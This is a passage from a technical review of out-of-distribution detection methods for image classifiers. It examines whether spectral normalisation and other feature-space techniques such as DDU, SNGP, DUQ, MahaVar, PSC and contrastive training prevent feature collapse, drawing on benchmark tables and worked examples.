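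The theorem is wrong as stated, because the proof adds the sizes of contributions that can partly cancel. A counterexample needs only four pixels and a filter that keeps their average. Suppose one input is (1, 1, 1, −0.5) and the other is (0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference has a magnitude of 2.5 at zero frequency and 1.5 at each other frequency, so it meets the condition. But ReLU removes the −0.5 and raises the difference in averages from 0.625 to 0.75. If the correction is $-\tfrac56$ times the output of ReLU, which has a Lipschitz constant of $\tfrac56$, the block turns the first input into $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac16,-\tfrac12)$. The average of this output is zero, and the second input stays at zero, so the low-frequency difference vanishes.

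Smith and colleagues also note that the theorem does not cover images that differ mainly in fine detail, and that its condition must hold at every block, which they could not prove. The final averaging step in a standard Wide ResNet is another limit. The network reduces a 32-by-32 image to an 8-by-8 map, which can represent up to 4 cycles, and then averages each channel over the whole map to produce the 640 features. This average keeps only the zero-frequency component, so even a correct version of the theorem would guarantee much less about the final features than about the map before them.

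### What the networks did with real images

Since the proof fails, the case for the frequency explanation depends on experiments. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed the architecture to fit the analysis, for example by adding a blur before each reduction in resolution, including on the shortcuts around the blocks.

The low-frequency condition held for 80% of the MNIST inputs tested, 86% for FashionMNIST and 66% for CIFAR-10. It often failed inside the networks, holding in only 18% to 25% of cases after the first FashionMNIST block.

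They then checked whether each correction reduced the low-frequency distance between pairs of images. The table gives the share of cases in which it did. For all later blocks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, that share was 1.00.

| Limit per layer | MNIST, block 1 | MNIST, block 2 | FashionMNIST, block 1 | FashionMNIST, block 2 | CIFAR-10, all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
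| 3 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Limits of 0.95 and 0.99 also produced no violations. With limits above 1, violations were rare except in the first MNIST block, where results varied widely between training runs. On CIFAR-10, networks with loose limits violated the condition early in training but mostly satisfied it later. Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this.

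The perfect scores for Lipschitz constants below 1 may not be evidence about frequencies. Smith and colleagues describe the check in two ways. One filters the correction's output, as the theorem requires, and the other filters its input. Any correction with a Lipschitz constant below 1 automatically passes the second version, because it brings every pair of inputs closer together.

A larger problem for the explanation is that the networks without normalisation passed about as often as networks with limits of 3 to 9, and always passed on CIFAR-10. If ordinary training already produces corrections that preserve low-frequency distances, that property can't explain why adding spectral normalisation would improve a detector. It could still help to explain why residual networks have useful features.

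The requirement is also weak, because a correction can cancel 99% of a low-frequency difference and still pass, and the losses compound over many blocks. The tested pairs also came from the ID datasets, while a detector depends on the distance between ID and OOD images.

The detection results do not follow the pass rates either. Networks trained on MNIST distinguished it from FashionMNIST almost perfectly at every setting, including those where about 40% of cases failed in the first block. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.869 with a limit of 0.9, 0.897 with a limit of 3 and 0.902 without normalisation. On SVHN, the network without normalisation also had the highest average, 0.956, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

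### Searching for different images with the same features

Smith and colleagues also looked for feature collapse directly. They start from a real image and record its features. After making a small initial change to the image, they choose a random direction, remove the part that would alter the distance to the recorded features, and take a short step in the remaining direction. Repeating this moves the image farther from the original while its features stay almost the same. Each step needs one gradient instead of the full Jacobian, which makes the search practical for large networks.

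On CIFAR-10, the search moved images by 4.47 in pixel distance. Their features moved by 0.89 in networks with a spectral normalisation limit of 0.9 and by 0.67 in networks without normalisation. Spectral normalisation therefore seems to make collapse harder to find, although feature distances in different networks have no common scale.

Low-frequency changes moved the features less than high-frequency changes did, the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts. When the search could use only low frequencies, the features moved by 0.63 with a limit of 0.9 and by 0.48 without normalisation. With only high frequencies, they moved by 0.90 and 0.69. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the search finding images that violate the low-frequency condition inside the network.

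To test this, they inserted a low-pass filter after every residual block, which forces the condition to hold. The search could no longer find low-frequency changes that left the features nearly unchanged, though it still found high-frequency ones. This is the best evidence for their explanation, but the filters reduced accuracy so much that the network is not practical as a classifier.

### Is pixel distance worth preserving?

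A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly might still be a poor basis for a detector. If an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes color. The shifted image looks the same as the original, but the two are as far apart in pixel distance as an all-black image and an all-white one.

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) make this objection to smoothness constraints in general in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. They ask why anyone would train a network to learn features and then tie it to a rigid distance known to be a poor measure for natural images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also justify using learned features in DUE by noting that input distances mean less for images, but they constrain those features using input distance.

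Preserving only low frequencies would avoid the problem with the stripes, since blurring turns both images into the same grey. But it would be a bad choice when the important difference is a fine detail, such as a thin fracture in an X-ray.

Liu and colleagues reply that the relevant distance is one on the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface within pixel space on which realistic inputs lie. This also gets around the dimension theorem, because a map can be bi-Lipschitz on such a surface but not on the whole space. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) applies a similar idea to autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, and proposes a bi-Lipschitz penalty for cases where the compressed space has too few dimensions to preserve distances exactly. The paper notes that a map that is bi-Lipschitz on the whole space is also bi-Lipschitz on any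 surface within it, but the converse, which an image classifier needs, does not follow.

The bounds from spectral normalisation apply to straight-line distance between inputs, not distance along the manifold. Suppose realistic inputs lie on an almost closed circle of radius 10, with a gap of 1 between its ends. The ends are 1 apart in a straight line but about 62 apart along the curve. If feature distance must be at least 0.5 times straight-line distance, the features of the two ends must be at least 0.5 apart. The same bound on distance along the curve would require about 31. The upper bound also holds for distance along the curve, because a straight line is never longer than a path along the curve, but the lower bound, which prevents feature collapse, becomes weaker.

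The bounds apply to OOD inputs only if the manifold includes them, as it does in Liu and colleagues' definition. Such a manifold is plausible if the OOD inputs are ordinary photographs. If they can include noise or the output of a broken camera, the full set of inputs may have so many dimensions that the theorem applies again.

### Other ways to measure smoothness

Smoothness can be defined using distances other than pixel distance. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) points out that Lipschitz continuity is appealing because it allows a choice of distance for both inputs and outputs. Rosca and colleagues want designers to choose these distances for each task, and also to choose where in the input space a network must be smooth.

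An experiment on the two moons dataset illustrates the second choice, using a four-layer network with no residual blocks. The network fitted the two classes badly under spectral normalisation with a limit of 1, which restricted it everywhere, including where there were no data. It fitted them well with a gradient penalty, because the penalty acted mainly near the training data and let individual layers stretch distances by a factor of more than 1.

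Raising the limit from 1 to 10 also gave a much better fit, and so did rescaling the data. The same limit can therefore be strict or loose depending on the units of the input. Residual blocks partly avoid this problem because the condition for a lower bound compares the correction with the block's own input, which is in the same units. How strict a limit is also depends on training. Rosca and colleagues trained two MNIST classifiers with different learning rates and found that they differed in smoothness at the same test accuracy, so a single limit would constrain one more than the other.

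Rosca and colleagues propose measuring smoothness in a learned representation $z(x)$ instead of in pixels:

$$\|f(z(x))-f(z(x'))\|\le\|z(x)-z(x')\|.$$

If $z$ placed an image and a slightly shifted copy close together, this condition would make $f$ give them similar outputs, even if their pixels differed greatly. But the condition also holds when $z$ gives an ID image and an OOD image the same representation, so it does not prevent feature collapse. Rosca and colleagues add that $z$ must not discard information relevant to the task. This is hard to ensure for OOD detection, because the training labels do not indicate which information a detector will need.

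## Do stronger constraints give better detection in independent tests?

If these detectors work because the network distorts distances less, tightening the constraint should improve detection, at least until the network becomes too restricted to learn. Postels and colleagues (2022) tested this by training DUQ, SNGP and DDU at a range of constraint strengths. They concluded that constraint strength was not strongly linked to OOD detection or to how well the uncertainty estimates predicted the classifier's mistakes.

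### Varying the strength

The test used small networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained to classify MNIST digits. To shift the data gradually, Postels and colleagues rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. They then measured how well each method's uncertainty separated right predictions from wrong ones. They call this calibration, but the measure depends only on the order of the uncertainties, not on whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

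Their measure sorts the $N$ predictions from most to least certain. Let $F(q)$ be the accuracy on the most certain fraction $q$, and $F_R(q)$ the accuracy when the order is random. The area under the lift curve is

$$\text{AULC}=-1+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F(i/N)}{F_R(i/N)}.$$

The relative score is this area divided by the area for a perfect ordering. It is 0 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering. Suppose two of four predictions are right. A perfect ordering puts both of them first, so the accuracies are 100%, 100%, 67% and 50%, and the area is 0.58. The order right, wrong, right, wrong gives an area of 0.33, so its relative score is 0.33 / 0.58 = 0.57.

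The table shows how this score correlated with regularisation strength. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their ranks.

| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | 0.58 | 0.61 |

In DUQ, a larger penalty weight means a stronger constraint, so the coefficient of −0.83 means that stronger constraints were strongly correlated with worse ranking of errors. In SNGP and DDU, the parameter is the spectral limit, and a smaller limit means a stronger constraint. The constraint had opposite effects in these two methods, but Postels and colleagues do not specify whether they reversed the sign to account for this. If they correlated the score with the raw limit, tighter constraints hurt SNGP and slightly helped DDU, and if they reversed the sign, the opposite is true.

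These two correlations may also be noise. Postels and colleagues tuned the limit over eleven values between 1 and 15. If the correlations come from those eleven values, a Pearson coefficient must exceed about 0.60 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and neither does.

For OOD detection, the paper gives scatter plots but no correlation coefficients. Postels and colleagues tested whether networks trained on MNIST could detect FashionMNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and saw no influence of the constraint on AUROC. They suspect this is because Euclidean distance between images means little in so many dimensions. Only one method showed a clear positive link between constraint strength and the ranking of errors, and it trains the network to reconstruct its input rather than limiting distances.

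I would not read this as proof that the constraint is useless.

A correlation only detects a steady trend, so it can be zero for a constraint that helps up to a point and then hurts. The experiment was also a poor test of the theory. Postels and colleagues describe the network as an ordinary multilayer perceptron and mention no residual connections, without which spectral normalisation gives no lower bound on distances. The first layer also reduces 784 pixels to 100 units, so no setting could have preserved all distances.

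### Predicting errors as the data shift

Detecting OOD inputs and predicting errors are different tasks. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, which the classifier may or may not recognise. Postels and colleagues tested error prediction on versions of the CIFAR test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. They also tested it on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel, using Cityscapes photographs with the same corruptions and images from the driving simulator CARLA. In CARLA, they lowered the sun from overhead to just below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps.

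The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. Dropout here means switching off random units during several forward passes and measuring how much the predictions disagree.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
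| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

SNGP beat softmax entropy on three of the four datasets. On CARLA its AUROC was 0.001 lower, although the paper's text reports a win on all four. SNGP was also fast, taking 0.44 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 5.17 for ten dropout passes and 0.36 for a plain network. DDU did worse than softmax entropy on all four datasets. On CARLA it was slightly worse than chance, meaning that wrongly labelled pixels tended to score as slightly more familiar than correctly labelled ones.

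These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the constraint. SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalisation but rank at opposite ends of the single-network methods, so the way each turns features into a score probably matters more. SNGP computes its uncertainty from its class predictions, while DDU's density doesn't use them. For DUQ, Postels and colleagues list a gradient penalty weight of zero on CIFAR-10, as on MNIST, so its result of 0.773 seems to come from a centroid network trained without the penalty.

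### Why density can miss errors

In the worked example of Mahalanobis distance, point B lay midway between two centroids, at a distance of only 1 from each, and point A lay off to one side at a distance of 4. B therefore counts as familiar under a density score and A as unfamiliar, even though the classifier's prediction can be less reliable at B. Its confidence there is 50%, so its prediction is a guess, while its prediction at A is probably right if the sideways displacement comes from a change in lighting that doesn't affect the label.

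Postels and colleagues give a similar explanation: features contain information about the input that is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. They add that DDU fits its density to the features of a single network with fixed weights, so its score cannot capture uncertainty about those weights.

Even a perfect detector of shifted data can be mediocre at predicting errors. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 clean images right and 65 of 100 corrupted ones. A score that ranks every corrupted image above every clean one, but orders the images within each group at random, has an AUROC of 1 for detecting corruption. Its AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.73, because the classifier gets most of the corrupted images right. Conversely, a score that ranks all 40 errors above the correct predictions, again with random order within each group, has an AUROC of only 0.65 for detecting corruption.

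DDU was designed to use softmax entropy for familiar inputs, not to rely on density alone for this task. The test is still relevant to anyone who uses density as a general warning signal, because a gradual shift has no obvious point at which inputs stop being familiar. DDU's earlier success at finding wrongly labelled pixels was on ordinary photographs from Pascal VOC, without a deliberate shift.

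### A large disagreement about DDU

Postels and colleagues also measured OOD detection, and DDU did much worse in their tests than Mukhoti and colleagues had reported. With CIFAR-10 as ID, DDU's AUROC on SVHN was 0.663, varying by 0.073 between runs, compared with 0.979 in the original paper. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.638. SNGP scored 0.925 on SVHN and 0.861 on CIFAR-100, and an ensemble scored 0.937 and 0.758.

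The architecture is unlikely to be the main cause, because Postels and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and DDU's inventors had obtained 0.948 with one. The training differed more. The DDU network in the 2022 test classified only 88.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.0% in the original experiments, and its listed spectral limit was 7 instead of DDU's usual 3. Postels and colleagues also reimplemented the methods, and they do not list public code for DDU. Whichever difference caused the drop, a detector is fragile if its AUROC can fall this far when someone else trains the network.

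With CIFAR-100 as ID, however, DDU detected SVHN better than the ensemble did (0.809 against 0.741) but was much worse at predicting errors on corrupted images (0.635 against 0.824). This difference between the two abilities is consistent with the argument about density. On CIFAR-10, DDU was poor at both, so irrelevant information in the features can't fully explain that result.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

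The library *probly* includes a much newer benchmark of all three methods. It uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and, for ImageNet, a pretrained ResNet-50 trained for another 20 epochs. Each result is an average over three runs, and the settings generally follow the papers that introduced the methods.

For CIFAR-10, the near OOD dataset is CIFAR-100, and the far ones are MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near datasets are NINCO and SSB-hard (classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's), and the far ones are textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table gives AUROCs.

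| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ten networks, disagreement | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ten networks, credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

DUQ and SNGP did worse than the plain network in every comparison. This seems to conflict with the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, which places DUQ in the top tier for OOD detection along with DDU and DUE, but the survey grades methods from the literature without running them side by side.

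DDU did well on CIFAR-10, where a single network roughly matched an ensemble of ten. On ImageNet it was slightly better than the plain network on far OOD images but 0.10 worse on near ones. The number of features probably contributed to the weaker ImageNet result. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so each class's covariance matrix has well over 700 directions with zero variance. CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem because it has thousands of images per class and the network used on it has 512 features.

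The benchmark does not show whether the constraint caused any of these differences, because each method also changes the score, the output layer or the loss, and no run removes only the constraint. DUQ and SNGP, tested as complete methods with their published settings, had no advantage over a plain network in this benchmark.

Changing only the score, without changing the feature map, can have a large effect on AUROC. The credal wrapper reuses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble. It takes the range of probabilities they give to each class and measures how much the entropy could vary within those ranges. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC by 0.017 on near OOD images and 0.024 on far ones. For SNGP, the benchmark draws 100 samples from the Gaussian process and compares several ways of measuring their disagreement. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.847 with the usual entropy-based measure.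 It was 0.563 with a measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely class, because the samples nearly always agree on that class.

*probly*'s closest test of normalisation by itself is selective prediction, where the system rejects its most uncertain predictions and the benchmark averages the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. DDU uses softmax entropy instead of its density for this task. It scored 0.928 on ImageNet and 0.995 on CIFAR-10, against 0.927 and 0.993 for the plain network. Normalisation seems to improve ordinary confidence only slightly, if at all.

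Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, tested a change to SNGP's output step on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Turning SNGP's uncertain logits into class probabilities normally requires an approximation or many random samples, because the average of a softmax over a Gaussian has no exact formula. They replaced the softmax with a separate function for each class whose average they can calculate directly, then divided by the sum over classes. They report better uncertainty estimates than with softmax sampling. This is further evidence that SNGP's results depend on its output step, but the experiment does not test what the feature map contributes.

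Tests that compare matched networks come mostly from the researchers who developed these methods: the ablations by Liu and colleagues and by Mukhoti and colleagues, and the experiments by Smith and colleagues, whose team overlaps with DUE's. In these tests, normalisation usually had a small effect on results for images.

### Tables, text and medical recordings

*probly* also tests active learning, using two tabular datasets among others. One describes handwritten capital letters by a handful of measurements and has 26 classes. The model starts with 1,000 labelled examples and adds 1,000 in each of ten rounds. Averaged over the rounds, a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples was 93.4% accurate, while DUQ reached 20% and SNGP 24% to 29%, depending on the score. DUQ and SNGP hardly learned the task, so the result reflects training difficulties rather than the quality of their uncertainty.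 DUQ did not collapse on the other tabular dataset, which has five classes, and reached 80% accuracy.

DDU trained normally on the letters, so its two scores can be compared there. Choosing examples by low density gave 94.3%, and choosing by softmax entropy gave 95.6%. On the five-class table, density gave 69.3% and entropy 83.9%, while a plain network with randomly chosen examples gave 87.5%. Density had beaten entropy in Mukhoti and colleagues' test on digits, but most of the images in that pool were ambiguous.

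For text, the matched comparison is Liu and colleagues' experiment on dialogue requests, where normalisation helped without providing a lower bound. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* also includes a test on dialogue requests. Its method keeps DUQ's centroids, drops the gradient penalty, and adds a layer of learned reference points and two loss terms. The paper reports better results than earlier single-network methods, but this does not establish that the penalty is unnecessary, because the comparison changes several parts of the method at once and the method's inventors ran it.

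Medical data provide good evidence on the difference between unfamiliarity and error. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, used recordings of the brain's electrical activity from two hospital datasets with more than 1,000 patients each. The classifiers had to recognise abnormal recordings in one dataset, and cognitive impairment or dementia in the other. They created OOD data by altering the test recordings in ways that can happen by accident, such as swapping electrodes, using the wrong sampling rate or filtering out some frequencies. Each altered recording can therefore be matched to its unaltered original.

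Scores computed from the classifier, including softmax confidence and ODIN, largely failed to detect the alterations. Scores from a separate model that had learned the distribution of the recordings without labels did considerably better, and their detection improved as the alterations became more severe. But both groups of scores helped predict the classifier's mistakes. Bomatter and Gouk conclude that a clinical system should combine them, because some mistakes come from unfamiliar recordings and others from familiar but difficult ones.

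None of their detectors constrains the feature map. The 2026 study of imagined movements comes closer to a matched comparison on brain recordings. In that study, normalising more of DDU's layers made no significant difference.

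## Can feature collapse be avoided without constraining the network?

In matched tests, spectral normalisation usually made little difference to the detection of unfamiliar images. Several other methods try to keep OOD inputs away from ID features without limiting how much the network stretches or shrinks distances. They all face a conflict between tight classes, which let a centroid detector use a low threshold, and a lower Lipschitz bound, which forces varied members of a class to stay apart.

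### Neural collapse

Ordinary training tends to pull the features of each class together. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the end point of this process in 2020 and named it neural collapse. The features of each class shrink towards their centroid, and the centroids spread out until they are equally far from the overall mean and from each other. The angle between any two of $C$ centroids, measured from that mean, then has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$, which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The last layer's weights for each class come to point towards that class's centroid, and the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest centroid.

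A fully collapsed class violates the lower bound but need not harm a detector, because a house-number image may still be far from every centroid. With Mahalanobis distance, the effect on detection depends on how much the OOD images move relative to the ID ones. If training shrinks the frogs' deviations tenfold and also brings house numbers ten times closer to the frog centroid, every Mahalanobis distance stays the same. Detection improves if the house numbers move closer by a smaller factor and gets worse if they move closer by a larger one.

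Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that collapse is also often weaker on test images than on training images. Suppose the features of training frog images have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, and those of new frog images have one of 0.5. An ordinary new frog image can then lie five training standard deviations from the frog centroid, so the threshold has to be higher to accept it.

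### Does collapse help or harm detection?

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that collapse helps OOD detection. They compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four OOD datasets. More collapsed layers detected OOD images better (a correlation of 0.77), but their features were worse for learning to recognise new classes (−0.60). The less collapsed layers therefore held more usable information about unfamiliar objects, yet were worse at detecting OOD images. However, layers differ in more than their degree of collapse, and the OOD score was computed from the logits, not from distances to centroids.

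Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 out-of-distribution scores alongside eight measures of feature collapse. Scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries did better on more collapsed features, while scores that measure what lies outside the main directions of the training data did better on less collapsed ones. They then trained a predictor on VGG-13 networks to pick promising scores for a new network from its collapse measurements alone. For each ResNet-18, it picked about eight scores, the best of which came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single score did.

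Much of that gain comes from having eight attempts. The improvement over random shortlists of the same size was about 36% on near and middle-distance OOD images and 65% on far ones. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did no better than a random shortlist. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say the association between collapse and detector rankings may not be causal.

Other researchers blame collapse for detection failures. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse concentrates the features' variation in a few directions, which makes detectors miss simple geometric structure. Researchers even disagree about what an earlier study by Haas and colleagues found. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it as evidence that collapse makes ID and OOD inputs harder to separate, while Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence of the opposite. Both papers agree that normalising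 feature length helped.

### Using the spread of distances across classes

MahaVar, the detector by Kim and Yoon, takes advantage of the regular arrangement that neural collapse produces. An ID image should be close to one centroid and about equally far from all the others, so its distances to the centroids vary a lot. The detector's unfamiliarity score is

$$s(x)=\min_c d_c^2(x)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c^2(x)\big],$$

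where $d_c$ is the Mahalanobis distance to centroid $c$ after feature normalisation and $\alpha$ is a tunable weight.

In a simplified example with Euclidean distance, ten classes have collapsed perfectly onto centroids of length 1. An ID image at its own centroid has a squared distance of 0 to that centroid and 2.22 to each of the other nine, so the variance is 0.44. An OOD image whose normalised features are at right angles to every centroid has a squared distance of 2 to all ten, so its variance is zero. But an OOD image whose normalised features point midway between two centroids also has a variance of 0.44, as does any other vector of length 1 in the space that the centroids span. In this ideal case, the variance measures how far the features lie outside that space. It cannot detect an OOD image that has collapsed onto a centroid, because that image has the same distances as an ID image.

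Kim and Yoon's theorem guarantees a higher variance for ID images only if the OOD features are nearly at right angles to every centroid. With perfect collapse, the cosine of the angle between an OOD feature and each centroid must have an absolute value below 0.33 for ten classes and below 0.03 for a thousand.

On ImageNet, adding the variance raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis++ from 0.878 to 0.886, averaged over three networks and five OOD datasets, and cut the false positive rate from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance alone had an AUROC of only 0.599. The gain in AUROC was 0.012 for both ResNet-50 and Swin-B but 0.003 for ViT-B, whose 768-dimensional feature space has too few dimensions for 1,000 equally spaced centroids. On CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.911, just below KNN's 0.918.

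Kim and Yoon tuned $\alpha$ on validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test datasets. The tuning matters, since raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.2 on ResNet-50 lowered the validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. But a variant with no $\alpha$ did as well on that network, so the gain there does not depend on tuning on OOD images.

### Reading an earlier layer

If two inputs have identical features at one layer, no later layer can separate them. Moving the detector to an earlier layer can therefore reduce but not increase the number of inputs that share exactly the same features. Probabilistic Skip Connections (PSC), a method by Jimenez and Katzfuss, moves the detector to an earlier layer of an already trained classifier.

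PSC makes two measurements at every layer. One is the share of the features' variance that lies within classes,

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance around the class centroids, $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance around the overall mean, and the trace adds up the variances. The other is the accuracy of a classifier that picks the nearest centroid. PSC chooses the most accurate layer with $r$ above 0.2, and combines the layers on either side of the cutoff if $r$ is very close to it.

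Jimenez and Katzfuss use $r$ as a proxy for sensitivity and centroid accuracy as a proxy for smoothness. Neither provides a Lipschitz bound, and a layer can pass both tests after complete feature collapse. In the toy problem where the label is the sign of $x_1$, a layer that outputs only $x_1$ has a within-class share of 0.36, and its nearest centroid gives the right label except for occasional errors caused by noise. This layer passes both tests but gives (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same features. Because the measurements use only ID data, PSC has to assume that a layer that still separates inputs within a class also separates them from unfamiliar inputs.

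In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation delayed collapse until the end of the network. Without it, $r$ fell below 0.2 earlier, but some layers before that point already classified about as well as the last one. Jimenez and Katzfuss also trained very small networks on the toy problem. With a tight spectral limit, the last hidden layer still separated a point from a copy shifted along the irrelevant coordinate. With a looser limit, the last hidden layer merged the two points, but an earlier layer still separated them.

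Earlier layers can be very large. The layer chosen in the ResNet-50 has 131,072 values per image, so a full covariance matrix would have 17 billion entries. PSC therefore compresses the features to a few directions per channel and then, like DDU, fits one Gaussian per class. The compression hardly changed centroid accuracy in any of four networks, and $r$ stayed above 0.2.

Compressing the features also has a statistical justification. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube containing ten of them would need sides 99.6% as long, so a point's nearest neighbours are hardly nearer than the rest. Real features are not spread so evenly, but in the paper's experiments, training each class to rely on only its most relevant features cut KNN's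 false positive rate on CIFAR-100 from 47% to 31%. Using too few features made detection worse, because they no longer held the information that separates ID from OOD inputs.

The OOD test of PSC used density to distinguish FashionMNIST images from in-distribution Dirty-MNIST images, which are a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits. The table gives AUROCs for this task and for using entropy to distinguish ambiguous digits from clear ones.

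| Task | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, spectral normalisation | ResNet-18, PSC | VGG-16 | VGG-16, PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits against clothing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Clear against ambiguous digits | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The plain ResNet-18 already scored 0.99, so its results cannot show that PSC replaces spectral normalisation. The VGG-16 improved, which suggests that an earlier layer can help a network without residual connections. Jimenez and Katzfuss did not test a normalised VGG-16 because, they say, DDU requires residual connections.

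The CIFAR-10 experiment measured calibration instead of OOD detection. With a Wide ResNet, PSC cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 to 0.5 percentage points, while spectral normalisation left it at 2.2. The improvement is useful, but PSC also replaced the output layer for this test, and good calibration on CIFAR-10 images doesn't establish that the network can recognise house numbers as out-of-distribution.

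### Training features to retain more of the input

Another way to discourage collapse is to train a decoder that reconstructs the input from its features. Suppose the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor $M$ and its reconstructions are never more than $e$ from the original. Then for any two inputs,

$$\|x-x'\|\le M\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|+2e.$$

If a decoder stretches distances by at most a factor of $M=2$ and reconstructs each input to within $e=1$, inputs 10 apart must have features at least 4 apart. Reconstruction can therefore supply sensitivity, but not smoothness, and only for inputs that the decoder reconstructs well, which training does not ensure for OOD inputs. However, if a house number and a frog share the same features, the decoder produces the same picture for both and cannot reconstruct both accurately, so a large reconstruction error could reveal the collapse. A drawback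 is that the features must also retain irrelevant details such as brightness.

Little evidence supports this approach. In the comparison by Postels and colleagues, stronger regularisation of this kind was associated with better ranking of errors but not with better OOD detection.

Contrastive training compares images with each other. In the version without labels, the network sees two altered copies of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to match them:

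$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_i'/t}}{\sum_k e^{z_i\cdot z_k/t}}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the normalised features of the two copies, $t$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the matching copy and the other images in the batch. If the network gives two different frog images the same features, the fraction can't exceed one half and the loss can't fall below 0.69. Training therefore encourages the network to preserve differences within a class, except those that the alterations remove. It encourages sensitivity to differences between training images and smoothness under the chosen alterations, without guaranteeing either. Detection depends on OOD inputs differing from ID inputs in the features that distinguish training images.

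Unlike self-supervised contrastive training, supervised contrastive training treats all images of a class, such as frogs, as matches, so its loss does not penalize merging their features. It therefore produces compact classes and does not encourage the network to retain differences within a class.

Harun and colleagues discourage collapse more directly, by penalising training images that lie close together in feature space. The penalty for each image is $-\log$ of the distance to its nearest neighbour in the batch, which is 2.3 at a distance of 0.1 and 6.9 at 0.001. They use this penalty to keep features useful for learning new classes. For OOD detection, they add further layers to collapse the classes again.

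### Compact classes on a sphere

CIDER (2023) does the opposite of imposing a lower Lipschitz bound. It normalises all features to length 1, placing them on a sphere, and trains with one loss that pulls each image's features towards a prototype for its class and another that pushes the prototypes apart. In *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025) object that CIDER moves its prototypes throughout training and can leave them less spread out than possible. Their method, DHE, computes the prototypes before training and keeps them fixed. They prove that, for $C$ classes, the total spread is greatest when every pair of prototypes has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$, the same arrangement that neural collapse produces.

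DHE then trains the network to maximise

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z\cdot\mu_c/t}}{\sum_j e^{z\cdot\mu_j/t}}$$

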